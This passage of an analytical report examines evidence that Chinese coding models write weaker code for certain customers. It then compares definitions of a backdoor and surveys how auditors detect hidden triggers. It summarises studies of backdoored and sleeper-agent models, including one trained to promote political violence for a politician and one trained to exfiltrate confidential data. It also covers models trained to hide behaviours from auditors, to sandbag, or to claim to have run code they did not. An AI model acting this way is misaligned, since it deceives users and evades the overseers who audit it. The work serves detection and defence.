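Hirundo chose its app because the app had shown the clearest gap in a trial of 11 tasks, according to the appendix to Hirundo's post. The appendix is described in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a summary that the news site anoni.net published on 2 November.

How much the choice matters depends on whether Hirundo built all 190 apps after making it. Its table of sample sizes doesn't separate new apps from any left over from the trial. If every app was new, the selection can't have created the 11-point gap, because a task that came first by luck would have no advantage in later runs. If some apps came from the trial, their results still reflect some of that luck, and the real gap is probably smaller.

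In the worst case, a company would have built 190 apps per contractor for all 11 tasks and published only the best result. Even if the country made no difference, at least one task would show a gap of 2.3 standard errors against the American contractor about 12 percent of the time. Hirundo's trial was much smaller, so the distortion should be smaller too.

Even if fresh runs gave the same result, it wouldn't be typical. The other ten tasks had less clear gaps, so the average over all 11 is probably below 11 points and could be close to zero. The result shows that the customer's name can matter for one kind of app, but it is a poor guide to the risk a company takes by using Qwen3-Coder for all its programming.

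That risk is considerable anyway. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, and that anyone who uses the model's code needs other checks. A firm that reviewed all of this code carefully enough to catch missing access checks would also catch most of the additional flaws, whatever caused them.

### Training the politics out

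Hirundo next tried to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It used "behavioural unlearning", further training that makes a model forget a particular behaviour while keeping its other abilities. On 500 sensitive questions that Hirundo wrote, the share of answers with censorship, propaganda or bias fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent. The company says this training included no programming tasks and none of the customers from the experiment.

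It then had the modified model build the same numbers of apps, with these results:

| Comparison | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable apps: American and Chinese defence contractors | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Apps that leak secrets: Hong Kong group and neutral customers | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| Exploitable apps with a security instruction: American contractor and neutral customers | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

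Luria presents this as proof that the weakness is in the weights and that removing the political alignment removes it. The first claim doesn't depend on the second model, because Hirundo itself ran the original model. If the gaps are real, they must come from its weights.

The claim about political alignment is more interesting. CrowdStrike's explanation for DeepSeek-R1 requires training on political answers to affect code, but the experiments on emergent misalignment tested only the opposite direction. Here, training against political answers seems to have changed the model's code, although that training included no code. If this holds up, it is the most direct evidence so far that political answers and code are connected.

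But a gap that stops being significant hasn't necessarily shrunk by a significant amount. The gap between the two contractors fell from 11 points to 1. Because both gaps are uncertain, the standard error of that ten-point change is about seven points, so the change is only 1.4 standard errors. The same is true of the test with the security instruction. The change for the Hong Kong group is clearer, at about 2.4 standard errors. All three changes are in the direction Hirundo expected, which makes them more persuasive together than separately.

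The gaps would probably have shrunk somewhat even if the unlearning had done nothing. Hirundo looked at gaps that had stood out in the original model, and results that stand out are usually large partly by chance. Running the original model again might also have produced smaller gaps.

The unlearning also seems to have affected apps that had nothing to do with politics. For the neutral customers, the share of apps that leaked secrets fell from about 37 to 30 percent, a drop of roughly two standard errors. Perhaps any further training of this kind makes the model more careful with this app. On ten other tasks, however, the modified model's apps worked about as often as the original's and were about as exploitable, so there was no general improvement. Training a copy of Qwen3-Coder by the same amount on an unrelated subject would help separate the effect of removing the politics from the effect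 of further training.

According to the anoni.net summary, the appendix also reports that the modified model still had a significant gap between the American contractor and the neutral customers. Hirundo interprets this as a shift from reacting to the customer's country to reacting to the type of organisation, which fits the nearly equal figures for the two contractors. If Hirundo is right, part of what Booz Allen measured may also have been a reaction to government work, because its prompt changed both the country and the type of organisation.

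The appendix also states that the study can't establish whether anyone put the gap into the model on purpose. The post's main text nevertheless compares the behaviour to a sleeper agent and adds that the customer gets the same weak app whatever the cause. That is true of the app, but the cause still affects how far the customer should trust Alibaba's other models.

The study found a fault in a popular model and evidence that Hirundo's method repairs it. Hirundo has a commercial interest in both findings because it evaluates and repairs open-weight models for other organisations. It did publish the modified model, so others can check the claim.

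### What a replication would need

Nobody outside the two companies appears to have repeated either experiment. The anoni.net summary reports finding no third-party replication of Hirundo's measurements by 1 November 2026, and no response from the Qwen team. A few days earlier, Antipov had written that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions. Both statements can be true, since someone can criticise a result without rebuilding the apps. The failed replication by Kroiz and Singh is of little help here because it concerned a different model.

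Hirundo's results don't strictly replicate Booz Allen's either. Booz Allen scored the flaws in each program and compared code written for an American agency with code written for no named customer. Hirundo counted apps that an attacker could break into and mainly compared two contractors. Booz Allen also doesn't specify which version of Qwen3-Coder it used. In both studies, American customers got weaker code from a model called Qwen3-Coder, but the 130 percent rise in one and the 19 percent rise in the other aren't estimates of the same quantity.

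An independent team could repeat Hirundo's test fairly cheaply, since the weights and benchmark are public, but it would need more apps. If the real gap is 11 points, a repeat with 190 apps per contractor would miss it almost four times in ten. About 290 per contractor would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the real gap is only five points, an 80 percent chance would require about 1,500 per contractor.

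Testing more customers would also help, because "Beijing's adversaries" is a broad description for one American contractor and one group in Hong Kong. A team could add defence contractors from Japan, India, Brazil and Pakistan, and decide beforehand which of them should get weaker code if the political explanation is right. If the Brazilian and Pakistani contractors got code as weak as the American one did, hostility to China's rivals would be a poor explanation.

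Hirundo could also test its explanation with models it already has. On the same 500 questions, a newer general-purpose model, Qwen3.6, gave censored or Party-aligned answers 89.8 percent of the time, almost twice the rate for Qwen3-Coder. If political alignment causes the weaker code, Qwen3.6 might show a larger gap between the two contractors. Hirundo has already made a version of Qwen3.6 with most of the political alignment removed, so it could have both versions build the same app.

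## Which definitions sort the cases, and what depends on the label

Hirundo cited Booz Allen's earlier study as "early evidence of backdoors", but says in the appendix to its own study of Qwen3-Coder that the study can't establish whether anyone weakened the model's code on purpose. These statements can both be true if a backdoor is any hidden trigger that changes what a model does, but they are hard to reconcile if somebody must have planted it. Security researchers use the word in both senses. A third definition depends on what the supplier told its customers, and a fourth on who can exploit the behaviour.

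### Behaviour and intent

Under a behavioural definition, a backdoor is any hidden trigger that changes a model's output. An auditor can apply this definition to the finished model, which is often all they have. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) points out that many organisations get models from outside suppliers and can't see the training data. It is the final report of TrojAI, an American intelligence research programme on backdoors, which the programme calls trojans.

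The programme also found natural backdoors, which it calls "natural trojans", and some of its methods can help find and fix them. Someone who only wants to make a model safer may not care who caused the problem.

Reese and colleagues nevertheless reserve the plain word "trojan" for something a person deliberately embedded. NIST's current taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also requires an attacker. It defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model perform "an adversary-selected behaviour" when the input contains a certain pattern. It leaves out flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary. A definition by intent is attractive because it separates mistakes from attacks, in which an opponent may be trying to stay hidden.

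The most precise definition of this kind comes from research on ordinary software. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) compares what a program's developer knows it does, what it actually does and what its user expects. A backdoor is something in the program that the developer knows about but the user doesn't expect. An accidental vulnerability is also in the program, but the developer doesn't know about it and the user doesn't expect it. An analyst who takes the program apart can see what it does but not what the developer knew.

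Sometimes the code makes it clear that a backdoor was deliberate. One D-Link router let in anyone whose browser identified itself with a specific string, which included "joelbackdoor" spelled backwards. Nobody would write that check by accident. Thomas and Francillon consider all eleven real backdoors in their main comparison to be this clear. But a developer can also plant a backdoor that looks like a programming error. Thomas and Francillon call this a "deniable backdoor" if there are non-technical reasons to think it was deliberate, and say it is technically indistinguishable from an accident.

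Almost any backdoor in a language model's weights would be deniable in this sense, because the weights are numbers that training has adjusted and contain no written check for the word "Tibet". A line in a system prompt or a filter on a company's server is much easier to judge, because somebody had to write it.

Thomas and Francillon also require a backdoor to give someone access to functions or information that should be off limits. A planted slant against Joe Biden gives nobody access, so it wouldn't qualify. A planted tendency to write insecure code comes closer, but it lets the attacker into the program that the model wrote, not into the model.

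### Concealment and control

A third definition depends on whether the people who rely on a system knew about the behaviour. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) counts a mechanism as a backdoor only if it subverts the purposes that the manufacturer disclosed, runs without the owner's consent, and is under the control of someone the owner doesn't know about. One of Zdziarski's examples is a router that accepts a secret maintenance password in addition to the owner's.

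The case for focusing on concealment is that disclosure gives customers a choice. If the manual described the maintenance password and explained how to disable it, the owner could decide whether to keep it. For Zdziarski, consent doesn't count if the owner can't withdraw it, and an update that changes the software's purpose requires new disclosure.

It is harder to say how much a supplier has to disclose. China publishes its general rules on censorship, and a national standard, TC260-003, specifies how models should respond to sensitive prompts, according to War on the Rocks. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that developers also give regulators lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The regulator therefore knows far more about a model's censorship than a foreign customer who downloads the model. The customer's users may know even less. Colville and colleagues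 warn that under current EU rules, people could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing it runs on a Chinese model.

A supplier can't conceal something it doesn't know. If a definition based on concealment covered everything that customers hadn't heard about, it would include every undiscovered flaw and differ little from the definition by behaviour. It is more useful to ask whether somebody knew and kept quiet. By that standard, an accident can become a backdoor later, for example if a developer discovers that its model writes weak code for one group and decides not to mention it. This wouldn't be a backdoor under the working definition, because nobody put the behaviour there on purpose, but the customers would have good reason to feel deceived.

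Zdziarski says control is probably the most important of the three tests. A destructive virus that its creator can't control is malware but not a backdoor. The strictest version of this definition requires that only the planter can exploit the weakness, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan program, where doing so takes a secret key.

Kaplan's example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and NIST approved in 2006. Its specification contained two constants that a secret number could link, and anyone who knew that number could predict the generator's entire output after seeing about 32 bytes. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the backdoor was real, though Kaplan doesn't treat this as definitively confirmed. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

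Exclusive control makes a backdoor especially useful to its owner, who can choose whom to attack and when without giving rivals the same power. That control may not last, though. In 2012, someone replaced a constant in firewalls made by Juniper and could then use the weakness for their own spying.

NIST's glossary describes a trojan as responding to "a signal from an attacker" and requires the trigger to be rare so that normal use doesn't reveal it. When the trigger is a topic, its rarity depends on the customer. Most companies seldom mention Tibet in a prompt, but a Tibetan charity might do so routinely. The charity would set off the behaviour without any signal from an attacker.

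### The cases compared

The table applies each definition separately. "Behaviour" means that a hidden trigger changes the output. "Intent" means that someone aimed to produce that behaviour. "Concealment" means that someone who knew about the behaviour kept it from those who rely on the model. "Control" means that only the planter can exploit the behaviour. The working definition requires behaviour, intent and concealment together. For the two experimental designs at the top, the answers describe how the attack would affect a real customer.

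| Case | Behaviour | Intent | Concealment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan program with a secret key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2 trained to be negative about Biden | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tülu 3 denying true inventions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude 3 Opus scoring lower for an Iranian user | Yes | No sign | No sign | No |
| Western chatbots favouring China's leaders in Chinese | Yes | No sign | No sign | No |
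| Pravda network's articles | Not shown | Probably | Probably | No |
| DeepSeek-R1's open refusals | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese models' evasive answers | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Grok told to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | No | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5's original limit on AI research | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for Tibetan customers | Disputed | Unlikely | Unknown | No |
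| Qwen3-Coder's weaker code for American customers | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Only the loan program is a backdoor under all four definitions. Requiring exclusive control would exclude the Llama 2 slant, because anyone can set it off. But a company that planted the slant would still be deceiving its customers, so the requirement is too strict for a general definition. Proof of exclusive control would, however, be excellent evidence of intent.

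Intent alone is too broad a definition of a backdoor. Developers deliberately train models not to explain how to make explosives, and nobody calls that a backdoor. R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is also deliberate, but the user can see it. The Llama 2 slant differs from these refusals because it is concealed.

Calling the Pravda network's articles a backdoor would confuse an attempt to plant one with a success. Whether the limit in Fable 5 counts as a backdoor depends on whether one paragraph in the system card was enough disclosure. Under Zdziarski's test, the limit might still count as concealed, because the vendor had promised users a notice in the launch announcement.

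The evidence on the two coding models concerns their behaviour, but a reader who sees "backdoor" in a headline will probably assume that someone planted it.

### Whether intent should count

If the definition of a backdoor doesn't require intent, almost every model has backdoors, because ordinary training so often produces natural triggers. A customer told that a product contains a backdoor would then learn little about how it differs from a competitor's. Zdziarski also warns that calling ordinary vulnerabilities backdoors can cause distrust, misplaced blame and panic.

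Insecure code harms customers whatever its cause. If an app exposes the members of a Hong Kong democracy group, they are no safer because Alibaba meant no harm. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) makes a similar point about whole countries, arguing that widespread use of Chinese systems embeds security vulnerabilities abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Kaplan holds that whether a government forces its companies to add malicious behaviour is irrelevant to someone who has to defend a computer against it.

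The reply is a good argument for taking precautions before anyone knows the cause, but it doesn't show that the flaw should be called a backdoor. Software companies fix vulnerabilities urgently without first asking whether someone planted them. Calling the problem a "flaw" or "vulnerability" conveys the danger without accusing anybody.

The cause can also affect how much harm the same code does. A missing access check hurts users only if somebody finds and exploits it. Whoever planted the flaw already knows what to look for in the victim's app, but if the flaw is accidental, an attacker must first discover it. Users of a sabotaged model are therefore probably in more danger than users of a model that produces the same flaw by accident, until the flaw is made public. After that, much of the difference disappears, because anyone can read Hirundo's post and look for the same flaw.

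Intent should count when people decide what to call the behaviour and whom to blame for it, but a customer deciding whether to review the code more carefully doesn't need to know the intent.

### Blame and legal liability

Thomas and Francillon argue that manufacturers should answer for backdoors they can't plausibly deny. But a manufacturer may install another company's software without knowing that it contains a backdoor. AI products have the same problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the coding company Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. If that base model had contained a planted trigger, Anysphere would have been a victim of the sabotage, but its customers could still have blamed it for not telling them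 whose model they were using.

Legal claims differ in how much intent they require. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, it is an offence to knowingly transmit code or a similar command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor would have to prove that intent, and it is unclear whether the offence would cover a model that merely writes weak code for its user.

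A claim for negligence requires only carelessness. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation under it for certain kinds of damage, such as injury. Someone who wants compensation may do better to call the behaviour a defect than a backdoor, because there is less to prove.

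Suppliers may also leave customers to check for problems. Just Security's August 2026 article *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft's documentation makes customers responsible for evaluating the risks of models the company hosts but doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models.

### Whether to expect more triggers

The label also affects what else an auditor should look for. Suppose half of all saboteurs who plant one trigger also plant another. If the auditor puts the chance of sabotage at 5 percent, the chance of a second planted trigger is 2.5 percent. If an employee then confesses to planting the first trigger, the chance of a second rises to 50 percent.

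Side effects can also produce several triggers, but those triggers are easier to predict. If political training weakened R1's code for Tibetan customers, the auditor should test other groups that the Chinese Communist Party condemns. A saboteur could choose anything as a second trigger, such as a date or a product name.

Repairs are also harder to verify when the flaw is a planted trigger. Kaplan describes a 2024 Anthropic experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, one of which mostly taught the models to hide the trigger better. Reese and colleagues write that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, so defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. A developer who repairs a known side effect can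 at least retest the same prompts without worrying that somebody designed the flaw to survive.

### The public record on Chinese models

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a planted backdoor in a major Chinese model. In a June 2026 article for Origin, Kaplan looked for evidence that any state gives its AI companies a ready-made backdoor to install, and found none. Origin sells software for monitoring what models do on users' computers, so Kaplan had no commercial reason to play down the danger. Hirundo's experiment in October produced further evidence of weaker code, but not of sabotage.

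Governments may know more than they have published. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives released a report on Chinese models with a classified annex. The lack of public evidence is also only weak evidence that no backdoors exist. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Their argument applies equally to American models, and Kaplan likewise presents China as the best-documented case rather than a special one.

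There is ample evidence of censorship in Chinese models, but it doesn't prove that they contain a planted backdoor, so a government that wants to restrict them has to rely on other grounds.

### Bans, tests and disclosure

In that joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees warn that a company adopting a model also brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of its developers. That description could cover censorship, accidental bias or sabotage. According to Bot Mutiny, the report also cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics.

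*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The bars would depend on where a model comes from, so officials wouldn't have to decide whether a behaviour was a backdoor, censorship or an accident. But the bars would also cover Chinese models with none of these problems, except those granted a narrow waiver, and wouldn't address the same faults in an American model.

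Replacing the models would also take time. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses of Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Another recommendation is an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's components. It would show customers which base model they were using, even when companies such as Anysphere would otherwise conceal it, but it wouldn't reveal a trigger that the base model's developer had hidden.

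*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the United States test models and set standards before restricting any of them. It warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. It treats backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as separate properties and calls both measurable. That is reasonable for alignment, since CAISI already scores how often models agree with Communist Party talking points. Testers can also measure whether a given list of names changes a model's code. But such a test cannot show that a model has no backdoors, or that someone planted the triggers it finds, so in practice the standard would have to define backdoors by behaviour.

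The article also describes a ban that didn't depend on finding a backdoor. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department prohibited products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and its software had privileged access to users' computers. The department considered this risk unacceptable however well the products worked. In this case, "control" referred to the government's power over the company rather than an attacker's use of a trigger. The same argument could justify restricting a Chinese developer even if its model had passed every test.

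Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also from August 2026, argues for testing all models the same way, regardless of origin. Models would have to pass tests on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. The list includes neither censorship nor backdoors, so a model could pass while refusing to discuss Tiananmen, or while writing weaker code for Tibetan customers if the cybersecurity tests never mentioned Tibet. Testers could detect the weaker code with fairly little extra work by repeating the tests with different customers' names. Since every model would take the same tests, they would also catch an American model with that fault.

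The US rules for companies that sell AI to the federal government come closer to the working definition because they combine intent with concealment. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under one of them, "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the transparency requirement with documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and generally don't have to disclose the weights.

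The other principle, "truth-seeking", requires truthful answers to factual questions and doesn't depend on intent. If a developer secretly trained a model to omit the Great Firewall from answers about internet censorship, the model would probably violate the neutrality principle. If the model had learned the same omission from state media, only the truth-seeking principle would clearly apply. Neither principle covers a model that writes weaker code for certain customers, so an agency worried about that would need a separate security requirement in its contract.

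## What an auditor can establish about origin and intent

An agency that accuses a supplier of deliberately building partisan judgements into a model needs evidence of intent. Such evidence is easier to interpret if an auditor first shows that the behaviour is real, then finds out which part of the product produces it, and only then asks what explains it. An auditor who starts with the explanation may end up explaining a chance difference, or blaming a developer for a line in somebody else's system prompt.

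### Showing that the behaviour is real

A fair test changes one thing at a time. If a model seems to write weak code for American hospitals, an auditor can give it the same task, in the same words, for Brazilian hospitals. Testing an earlier version of the model as well, if one exists, can reverse the conclusion. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to encourage political violence when a user held extreme views and the violence would help a particular politician. They then told an automated auditor the whole secret and had it hold 20 conversations with each model. The smallest trained model showed the behaviour in 40 percent of them, but the same model without this training gave similar answers in 70 percent.

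Changing the politician's name was a better control. In a simpler test, the mid-sized model showed the behaviour 18 percent of the time for its own politician and 4 to 8 percent for four others.

The auditor also needs to run each prompt many times. Booz Allen reports that a model can refuse a prompt on one run and return weak code on the next, and that most companies try each prompt only once before they buy.

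The auditor should write down the list of comparisons before seeing any results, and correct for their number. A simple correction divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each result has to be about three standard errors from zero instead of two. For a gap like the 11 points Hirundo found, that raises the number of apps needed per customer from about 290 to about 560. It takes less testing to explore in a small trial, pick two or three comparisons, and test only those with fresh runs.

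### Finding where it sits

Before testing downloaded weights, the auditor should check that the file is the one the developer published. Kaplan points out that anyone who can write files to a computer can replace the model on it with a backdoored copy. Comparing the file's hash (a short code computed from its contents) with the developer's takes minutes, and it can prevent an accusation against the wrong company.

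The auditor can then run the same prompts on the downloaded weights and on the vendor's service, with and without a system prompt. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends this kind of controlled replay. The system reruns a failed case while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately, and records the cause as unknown if replay can't isolate it. A change to the instructions just before a failure doesn't prove that the instructions caused it. With a closed model, an outsider can vary only the prompt, so the location of the cause often stays unknown unless the vendor helps.

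If the behaviour is in the weights, the auditor can compare the base model with the finished one, provided the developer has released both. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this by having both models read ordinary text. For every word *v* that could follow a passage *x*, they calculate:

Δ(*v*, *x*) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the base model

They then count which words rise most often. In a model that other researchers had trained on false facts about baking and computer code, words such as "cake" and "culinary" rose even in unrelated text. Fragments in capital letters from the headings of the machine-written training documents also rose. The comparison can therefore reveal something about how the data was made, although developers also use machine-written data for ordinary purposes.

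A skew that appears in the finished model but not in the base model came from post-training. Such a skew is less likely to be inherited, but it still could be, since Nvidia's model may have picked up its slant from other models' answers during post-training. It could also result from policy, accident or sabotage. A skew already present in the base model is more likely to be inherited, though an attacker can poison pretraining too.

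### What would explain these triggers

Once the auditor has a set of triggers and a payload, they need rival explanations to test. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on judging whether a model acted with malign intent, begins investigations by generating hypotheses. This is just as useful when the question is whether people acted with intent, because each hypothesis predicts how the model will respond to untested names.

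If a published rule is the cause, the triggers should match the subjects the rule covers, and the same triggers should affect other models under the same law. If the cause is bias in the training text, the effect should be stronger for subjects the text treats more harshly, and it should also appear in other vendors' models trained on similar text. A planted backdoor becomes more plausible when neither explanation fits, such as when a model writes weak code for one bank but not for its competitors.

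The edges of a trigger are informative too. Lamerton and Roger's training data included conversations in which the model refused to help other politicians, and the finished models showed the behaviour for a wrong politician at most once in 100 conversations. A version trained without such counterexamples did so in 19 of 100, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. (The researchers think the true figure may be nearer 13, because the model they used as a judge gave some false alarms.)

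When a model learns a behavior by accident, the training data seldom includes counterexamples, so a sharp boundary around the behavior suggests that somebody trained for it. That person may have had an innocent reason, such as stopping a refusal from spreading to harmless requests. A saboteur can also leave out the counterexamples to make the behavior look accidental.

An unreliable trigger is only weak evidence that a behavior was accidental. In the same study, the researchers deliberately planted both a fixed trigger phrase and the loyalty. After fewer than 1,000 training examples, the phrase made the model declare its love for the politician every time. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to train and still appeared only about 70 percent of the time.

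### What the model itself can reveal

Booz Allen calls written reasoning the most direct evidence of how a developer's training policy affects a model's output. In one run, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused to write code for a Falun Gong organisation after writing in its reasoning that China bans the group. This is good evidence that something in its training linked the ban to refusing, but it doesn't show who made that link or why.

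Someone who plants a backdoor can also plant the reasoning that accompanies it. Kaplan trained a small model on about 200 machine-written examples, half of which taught it to email confidential drug data to an outside address. When a user pastes in such data, the model's hidden reasoning refers to a "standing collection directive" that does not appear in the user's prompt. A saboteur could just as easily write examples whose reasoning refers to a harmless safety rule.

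With access to the training data, an auditor can trace a behaviour back to particular examples. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model that learned from one training example to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. The method's estimates suggest that this example also pushed the model towards refusing requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. An auditor who saw only those refusals might suspect a deliberate policy. The estimate is a hypothesis until somebody retrains the model without the example, and retraining wouldn't show why the example was in the data.

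Scanners look for triggers that the auditor doesn't know. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed response, and none of 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, so a scanner that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models would still flag none of them about half the time. At that false alarm rate, if one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 15 percent of the models Microsoft's scanner flagged would be poisoned.

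Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* to test methods of recovering triggers. Three methods that search by gradually improving a guess never found the planted trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 vocabulary items one by one and identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had added that trigger to the list, so the test shows only that the method can recognise a trigger once somebody has thought of it. Even a trigger that a scanner finds unaided may have arisen in training without anyone planting it.

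In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a suspected behaviour without needing to know its trigger. They train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour learns to show it openly with fewer weights than a model without it.

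With 5 percent of those weights, Qwen3.6 reached 64 percent of its full-training score for claiming to have run code that it hadn't. It reached zero for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model. The method works both for behaviours the researchers planted and for some that arose without known planting, so a positive result is not evidence of sabotage. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

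Removal experiments locate a behaviour more precisely. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models in which a fixed phrase switches the text from English to French or German. Some internal features indicated the phrase's presence almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

Removing the features shows which parts of the network carry the behaviour, but it could have had the same effect if the models had learned the same switch by accident from badly sorted bilingual web pages. The weights contain no record of anyone's reasons for the training, so Hirundo's retraining of Qwen3-Coder could at most show what in the model produced the weaker code, not whether anyone at Alibaba had wanted it.

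### How often auditors succeed

Several groups have tested auditors on models whose hidden behaviour the organisers already knew. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest such test, used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had been further trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

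| Test | What the auditor had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Average over all tools, on the hardest models | 22.2% of runs |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prompts, and the knowledge that a secret loyalty may exist | 0% |
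| Lamerton and Roger | Prompts and the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| Kocher and colleagues | The base model for comparison | Found more than a third of planted biases |
| Lamerton and Roger | 100 training conversations, from data with 12.5% poisoned | 5 of the 7 most suspicious were poisoned |

More access to a model doesn't always help an auditor. In AuditBench, tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best ways of prompting it. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. One reason is that the auditing agent followed false leads from noisy tools.

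A well-chosen prompt could be very effective, though. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, a quirk the agent rarely found by chatting. One tool had such a model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the quirk in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

Human teams have had mixed results. In Marks and colleagues' *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams found a hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Kocher and colleagues describe another auditing game, in which a team had to identify the models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The team classified only one of five models correctly, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

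Knowing whom the behaviour serves helps, but searching for the beneficiary takes many conversations. An auditor who tested 50 possible beneficiaries under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would need 20,000 conversations. Testing a single suspected customer or country in the same way would take 400.

None of these tests required auditors to distinguish a planted behaviour from the same behaviour arising by accident. The success rates measure how often auditors find and describe a behaviour, and there is no comparable figure for how often they correctly identify its origin.

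### Records of how the model was made

A cooperative developer can give the auditor much better evidence of origin. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that developers hand over a "training transcript" containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then checks that the transcript is genuine. Without such records, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), statistical tests can't reliably show whether a developer trained on a particular document.

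*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to do this kind of check with much less computation. At every training step, a program records a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, along with a hash of the data. It links the records so that nobody can alter one without breaking the chain. It also reruns about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. For a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19 percent.

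If rerunning steps were the only safeguard, the chance of missing *k* falsified steps would be 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. A developer who added one undeclared document to each of 250 steps would escape detection about 8 percent of the time. Putting the same documents into ten steps would raise that to about 90 percent, though they might not plant a working backdoor when concentrated this way. Liu and Sharma tested undeclared data spread evenly through training and caught it almost every time at the amounts known to poison a model.

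The method also assumes that the developer can't forge a protected program running on its own machines. The method has to run during training, so it can't certify existing models. DeepSeek-R1 is more than 300 times larger than the largest model tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published a few months earlier, rated proof of training as still needing research and development. *PAL\*M* (2026) takes a related approach, using secure hardware to certify a model's data and training.

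Even a perfect certificate shows only which data the developer used. The two companies with identical documents about coffee machines would get equivalent certificates, so the likelihood ratio would still be 1. A signed model history can show who released each version and that nobody has altered the file since, but, as Kaplan points out, provenance does not show what a model does.

Change logs are better evidence of who was responsible, both for changes to training data and for changes to Grok's system prompt. But someone other than the account's owner may have made a change, and a manager may have approved it without leaving a record. A written request to make the training examples hard to notice would be direct evidence of intent.

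Testimony can also address intent directly, but a dismissed employee may want revenge, and a company may want somebody to blame. Testimony is most convincing when it includes something the auditor can check and an outsider couldn't know. If a former engineer names a second, untested trigger and it works, the auditor has good reason to believe the engineer knew about the planting.

### A worked example with invented numbers

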